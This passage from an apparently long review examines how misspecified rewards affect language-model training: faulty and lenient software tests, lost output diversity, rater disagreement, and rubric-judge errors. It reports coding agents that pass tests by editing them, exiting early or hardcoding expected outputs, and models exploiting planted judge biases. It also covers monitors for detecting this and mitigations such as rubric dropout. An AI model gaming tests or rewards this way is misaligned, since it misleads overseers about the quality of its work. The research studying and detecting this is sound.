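Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Two language models looked for test requirements that the issue didn't justify. For each suspect requirement, an agent wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed in that detail, then ran the tests. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected a patch that at least one of the models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed in 33 of 45 cases that the issue and the code left the detail open, so the true share may be somewhat lower than 55%, but it is still large.

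Many developers drop the tasks that a model never solves. This removes many faulty tests but keeps every faulty task that the model sometimes solves. In one training set, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the sometimes-solved tasks. The model learned almost nothing from the never-solved tasks, but the faulty tasks it sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups it learned from.

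To measure the effect, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

All three models trained on audited tasks gained more on average than any model trained on the original ones, though the differences are small and single runs overlap on each benchmark. Some repairs were very easy. One test required a particular error message, and adding a sentence with that message to the issue raised the base model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

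Lenient tests are also common in training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found that 30% of 17,861 tasks gave full reward to a plausible but wrong patch. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 of these tasks and trained a model on them. That model solved 59.1% of held-out problems after 200 steps, while a model trained on the same tasks with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Each model was trained only once. Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from stronger tests, but they had added them to only about a quarter of their tasks.

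Stricter tests can easily bring back the first problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites one in which 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected even the reference solution. Liu and colleagues sensibly required every added check to follow from the issue or from the program's established public behaviour.

A reward that rejects valid work can change how a model answers without making it less accurate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers written in a common format. The model learned to avoid the format and eventually did about as well as one trained with a perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. Those answers could still be correct,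 but they would be of little use to someone who reads only English.

### Losing variety

A model trained with a reward that accepts every valid answer can still learn to give only one. Under the ideal reward for the L-shape, a policy that always builds the same L gets the same reward as one that builds all 96 equally often. This is harmless if the user wants one L, but it matters when someone asks for ten story ideas and gets ten versions of the same idea, even though each deserves full marks by itself.

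Variety also helps with hard problems, because different attempts may succeed where the usual one fails. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its average pass@1 is 50% and its average pass@10 is 99.9%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, its average pass@1 stays at 50%, but its average pass@10 falls to 50%.

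Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. Models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems with many attempts. Gupta and Joshi report a stronger case in models trained on rewards they had generated themselves, for example by treating the most common answer as correct. Across three models, 21.6% of problems became unsolvable and only 0.7% became newly solvable. Pass@1 stayed level or rose, so it did not reveal the loss.

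*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested open-ended writing by asking 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. The models also learned from much the same text, so this result doesn't show that the reward caused the similarity.

One remedy is to reward an answer for being different as well as good. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies an answer's quality by a measure of how much its meaning differs from that of the others in its group. Suppose a model writes three comic stories and one sad one, each with a quality of 1, and a story's difference is the share of the other three that are of the other kind. Each comic story gets a reward of 1/3 and the sad one gets 1, so training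 makes sad stories more common. Because the two scores are multiplied, a story with zero quality gets no reward, however unusual it is. The method improved both quality and variety in writing tasks, and it raised pass@1 and pass@k in competition mathematics.

But the measure of difference is itself a proxy. Somebody has to decide whether two stories with the same plot but different names count as one story or two.

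### When people disagree

So far each task has had a goal set, even if nobody could list everything in it. But people can disagree about what belongs in the set, even in software. One issue in Zhang and colleagues' audit reports a fault with a certain kind of array and illustrates the cause with a plain integer. The two language models could not agree on whether a fix that handled only the arrays was valid. Human experts differ too. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked maintainers of these projects to judge patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents that wrote the patches had no chance to revise them in response to comments, as a human programmer would.

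People normally disagree about stories and holiday plans, and a single learned reward handles this badly. Suppose 60% of people prefer a comic story and 40% a sad one. The reward model learns, by the Bradley-Terry formula, to score comic stories higher than sad ones by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap accurately summarises the comparisons, but a policy that maximises the reward will write only comic stories.

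The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model reduces this effect. In the ideal case, training multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If 60% of people prefer comic stories to sad ones, the reference model writes both equally often, and β is 0.1, the ratio of comic to sad stories becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model then writes comic stories 98% of the time. With β = 1 the share would be 60%, but a penalty that strong would also limit what the model learns about quality.

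Collecting more comparisons from the same people would only make the estimate of the 60% more precise. *Artificial Hivemind* also found that reward models and language-model judges matched people's ratings less well when people disagreed about the answers. How accurately a reward predicts the majority's choice is therefore a poor guide to how well it serves everyone else.

### How the four approaches handle it

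A program can accept every valid result if someone can define what valid results have in common. A check that looks for an L in any position and orientation accepts all 96 without a list. Programs that compare an answer with a stored one are much less reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58% in general science. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested such checkers by rewriting the reference answer without changing its value, so that any rejection had to be a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, depending on the configuration.

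A judge can recognise valid answers that nobody expected, but it also tends to accept invalid ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no incorrect answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. *TinyV* (2025) combines the two by having a small language model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. This raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points, although the study did not report how often the small model accepts wrong answers. Rules can't do this first check for stories, so the judge has to assess every one.

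A learned reward can extend to valid results that were not in its training examples, as AGILE's did once its designers stopped treating likely successes as failures. But AGILE learned from examples of shapes that everyone would recognise. When people's tastes differ, a single learned reward follows the majority.

Disagreement between users is easier to handle if the assistant stays uncertain about the goal, because it only has to find out what this user wants. It can ask whether the story should be comic or sad, so the 40% of users with the less common preference no longer get the story the other 60% want. The assistant still needs a reward for each possible goal, which can be as narrow as a test for one sentence. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, each goal was one exact plan of a house. An assistant that put a window one block to the left lost points, even if the person would have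 liked the house just as much.

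## What happens when training optimises a misspecified reward

A reward that accepts failures can do more harm than one that rejects some valid work, because a model can still learn from the valid work the reward accepts. Training makes high-scoring results more frequent, so if the reward overrates some kind of failure, the model produces more and more of it, however rare it was at first.

### How a rare error takes over

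Suppose a judge scores a language model's answers. It correctly gives good answers a reward of 0.8 and poor ones 0.4. One answer in a hundred uses a trick, such as including a statement that it covers every point, and gets 1 when it deserves 0.2. The judge scores the other 99% correctly, and its average score is only 0.008 too high.

As with the comic and sad stories, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), and a smaller β lets the model change more.

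| Training | Good | Poor | Trick | Average proxy reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 3% | 19% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.05 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| β = 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Training on a misspecified proxy reward helps at first, because good answers score higher than poor ones. Later, answers that exploit the flaw in the proxy replace the good ones, and the intended reward falls below its starting level while the proxy reward keeps rising. Someone who monitored only the proxy reward would miss this decline.

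Random errors in the reward are much less dangerous than systematic ones. If a check gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, whatever the answer, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.2. Being correct still earns more, though the training signal is weaker and noisier. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in up to 20% of code-test results changed the final score by only about one point. By contrast, a trick that exploits a systematic error earns more than honest work every time. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, similarly argue that a judge's mistakes only add noise on a fixed set of answers, but that any systematic mistake becomes an incentive during training.

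Researchers had measured this pattern before rubrics became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies on learned reward models and tracked the results with a separate "gold" reward. The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell as training continued, which is known as over-optimisation. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that when rewards were misspecified, more capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one.

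### Coding agents that satisfy only the tests

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR all described programming agents that made tests pass without doing the task. Some changed the tests, some ended the program before a test could fail, and some wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs.

One way to detect reward hacking is to set a task that an honest agent cannot pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the problems in ImpossibleBench, where one expected value in the visible tests is wrong, so every correct solution fails a test. The study's instructions forbid changing the tests or writing special code for their inputs, and tell the agent to stop and explain if it cannot finish. An agent that passes every test must therefore have cheated.

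Ordinary tests can mislead even when they contain no trap. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests, which checks each feature separately. A hidden set checks combinations of the same features and adds no new requirements. For a database, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping records one at a time, while a hidden test may need all three in a single query. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible tests overrate the program.

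Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests. Across all agents, the gap grew by about 28 points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the test inputs. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

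Having fewer tests per line of code may explain part of the growth. The longest tasks had about nine times as much code as the shortest, but almost the same number of visible tests, 54 on average compared with 53.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. Honest programmers with limited skill also write programs whose parts work separately but fail together. Weaker models had larger gaps, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues found, which suggests that much of the gap comes from lack of skill. But an unfinished program and one written to cheat both get full marks on the visible tests, so training on those tests would reinforce the failure whatever its cause.

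### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the same process with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. For each subject, they trained one version with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. A reference panel of three more capable models from different companies graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades did not influence training.

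Every 25 steps, the team listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not at the previous check. They computed the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the new credits have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the share is 50%.

| Training judge | Wrong credits in medicine | Wrong credits in science |
|---|---|---|
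| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

These figures are conservative because a credit counted as correct if even one panel member agreed with the judge. The share of false credits could have risen partly because real improvement ran out while false credits continued at the same rate. But the answers also got worse. The medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% on HealthBench by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The reward from its own judge kept rising almost to the end. With the strong judge, the model reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem when trained with the weak judge. Their share of false credits in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

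Testing the judges before training would have given little warning. On the original model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the criteria and the strong one on 92%. Only 10% of the weak judge's verdicts were false positives. The gap was smaller when the judges were compared with medical experts on answers from older models. The weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. None of the answers in either test came from a model that had been trained against the judge for hundreds of steps.

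Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The bicarbonate question, on how much to give a patient with acidic blood, can illustrate each of them:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. It recommends 150 milliequivalents but omits "over four hours".
- In 34.6%, the judge filled in something the answer left unstated. The answer recommends a partial dose without explaining why, and the judge credits it with the explanation.
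- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something related but less precise. The answer advises correcting the acidity "gradually", and the judge credits it with the specific dose.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the different types occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore leaves a policy fewer mistakes to exploit, but they are of the same kinds.

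### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

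The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. Across 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of presentation, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding something, such as a false statement. If every criterion rewards an inclusion, an extra sentence can raise the score but never lower it, so the best strategy is to mention everything the rubric might reward. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's and contained more false claims. The share of inclusion criteria it met rose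 from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

A rubric's author can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but not every way an answer might mislead. Ordinary training doesn't penalise faults the author forgot, whereas inverse reward design would leave the agent uncertain about how much they matter.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the team did not train another model on more balanced rubrics. The judges without a rubric also had instructions to rate five named qualities, including conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions favour the original model, so the 78.4% is not a neutral measure.

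HealthBench offers a partial check. Its physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. Judgements made with and without a rubric agreed on 58.5% of HealthBench questions, compared with 27.8% of the team's own questions. This is consistent with more balanced rubrics missing less. But the questions also differed, and the trained model's answers had lost less quality on HealthBench, so the rubrics may not fully explain the higher agreement.

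### How accurate a judge must be

Experiments by Plesner and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench and on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with rubrics written by experts. They chose 12 of 52 candidate judges for training, and three expensive models then graded the results.

Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, was the best compromise between cost and quality. Models trained with its grades scored an average of 1.0 point below those trained with the best judge in each test. Its grading cost 98.8% less than grading by the three expensive models. On one sample, grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. An even cheaper option saved 99.7% and came within 2.7 points of the best judge on average, but on one part of HealthBench it fell 6.2 points short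 and achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

The savings are relative to the three expensive models, but the scores are relative only to the best of the judges the team used in training, which did not include those three. A model trained with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge might have done better than any the team trained.

The next table shows some of the results on HealthBench's hard questions. Agreement is the share of verdicts on which a judge matched the expensive models.

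| Training judge | Agreement | Score of 8-billion model | Score of 1.7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 16% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 28% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29% | 19% |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21% | 3% |

Agreement is more useful for identifying very poor judges than for ranking the rest. LFM2 24B's agreement was little better than chance, and the smallest model trained with it ended up writing answers about one token long. But Qwen3 8B, which had respectable agreement, did even more damage to the larger model, and the researchers could not explain why. Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers can't show which of its mistakes a policy will learn to cause, and the same limit applies to corrections for length bias.

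The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their strong judge, while Plesner and colleagues included it among their cheap ones. The weak judge in the Mahmoud study lowered the medical model's HealthBench score by about 4 points by the end of training, which is within the range of losses that Plesner and colleagues found for cheap judges.

The training runs also differed in length. The HealthBench runs with cheap judges used about 12,000 questions, counting repeats. The medical model with the weak judge used more than 60,000, and by a rough calculation its HealthBench score peaked after about 26,000. The shorter runs may have ended too early to show any decline.

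Plesner and colleagues graded their models with the same kind of rubric that had trained them, so a model that learned to write long, inaccurate answers that met more criteria would get a higher grade. The team did not test for reward hacking, but they noticed that answers to the PRBench questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of the answers, depending on the run. The scores don't show whether the extra text was useful detail or padding.

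The results are therefore good evidence that an inexpensive judge can apply a rubric well enough for training, provided someone checks the trained model as well as the judge. They don't show that the rubric measures what its author wanted, and paying for a better judge would not change that.

### Planting a fault in the judge

A real judge has many faults at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones a policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known fault at a time, in an environment called CHERRL. The reward was

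score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was a set of particular words, a particular layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, which made eight runs.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the cases. To explain the timing, the researchers measured how each feature related to quality during the first 60 steps. They divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

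| Rewarded feature | Tasks | Ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

When a misspecified reward gives a bonus for some feature of an answer, the model learns to exploit it sooner if that feature tends to appear in good answers, because training reinforces the two together. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad answers, so the model took much longer to learn that it raised the reward. The self-praise bonus also did the most damage on HealthBench. The original model scored 42.8, training without a planted fault raised this to 47.4, and training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A run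 can therefore seem normal for hundreds of steps before the model starts exploiting a fault that severely harms its performance.

In the other two runs, the model never found the bonus, probably because it rarely wrote blessings in instruction tasks or used the rewarded layout in medical answers. An error in the judge does no harm until the policy happens to trigger it. But six or eight runs of one small model can't show which errors are safe to ignore, and a bonus of 0.5 is large compared with many natural biases.

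### Noticing when to stop

Planted faults have a known starting point, so researchers can use them to test detection methods. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the training logs and compares early answers with late ones to find shortcuts that become more common. The agent wasn't told which feature earned the bonus. The best version detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step fell outside the team's reference ranges by only 11 steps in total. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed three of the runs. The agent can help researchers decide when to stop a run, but it doesn't show them how to repair the reward.

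Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no other judge. They showed the rubric to the model in training, let it write answers, and measured how likely those same answers would be without the rubric. The measure is the average, per token, of

log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)

This measure is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's own score showed no such plateau. The measure helps detect a judge's errors, but a model that had fully learned a lopsided rubric would also score near zero.

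### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make shortcuts less rewarding by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. Within a step, all answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

On average, randomly leaving out criteria changes only the scale of the rewards. The intended effect comes from the added variation. Suppose answer X leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, while answer Y leads by 1 point on each of six. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by 3 points on average. The standard deviation is 3 for X and only 1.2 for Y, because X loses its whole lead half the time. Learning should therefore be less steady for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition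 and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

GPT-4o-mini judged the models during training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded them on other sets of questions. When no criteria were dropped, the 8-billion-parameter medical model reached 31.2% on HealthBench's hard questions around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The table shows the effect of dropping about half the criteria.

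| Test of the 8-billion model | Peak without dropout | Peak with dropout | Steps 400–600 without | Steps 400–600 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hard questions | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA, science questions | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The largest gains across all model sizes were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best, while dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

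Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which makes randomly removing criteria less effective. If two criteria both reward a clear summary and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and removed them together, which improved the results further for every model size.

Dropout reduces the decline without stopping it. On the science questions, the model still lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have given a better model than either full run. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, but it only had to grade occasional checkpoints. Where the stronger judge is affordable, early stopping seems more valuable than dropout, which is a cheap protection for runs that go on too long. The stronger judge also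 followed a rubric, so these gains, too, are no evidence about faults that rubrics omit.

### Fixed checks, penalties and new criteria

Another way to reduce a judge's errors is to have it judge fewer criteria. Yu and colleagues did this for questions about images. If a criterion has an exact answer, such as the time on a clock, a language model only copies the value from the response, and ordinary code compares it with the correct one. The language model judges only the criteria that code can't check.

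Using the code made almost no difference to accuracy on ordinary responses (95.0% with it, 95.3% without), but it reduced false positives on responses that the team had made to expose faults. The rate fell from 21.2% to 18.0% on responses written to fool the judge, and from 15.1% to 11.5% on responses that never settled on a final answer. Hiding the correct value from the language model also helped, because the model might otherwise copy it. When the model could see all the information, false positives on the deceptive responses rose to 22.4%.

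The same system gives zero reward to any response that fails an essential criterion, repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. In the bicarbonate example, making the recommended dose an essential criterion would cut the dangerous answer's reward from 0.29 to 0. But one mistaken verdict on an essential criterion also reduces a good answer's reward to zero. Across three sets of training data, models trained with the full system averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models whose reward depended only on the final answer. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

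Penalties could also correct the imbalance between criteria for what to include and criteria for what to avoid, but only for faults that someone has thought of. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria against specific errors and updating rubrics during training, though they tested neither. Updating lets new criteria target new behaviour, such as padding answers. Some methods in Chen and colleagues' survey compare the current model's answers with a reference model's, which could reveal such a change. But a judge that mistakes padding for thoroughness would write a new criterion that rewards padding.
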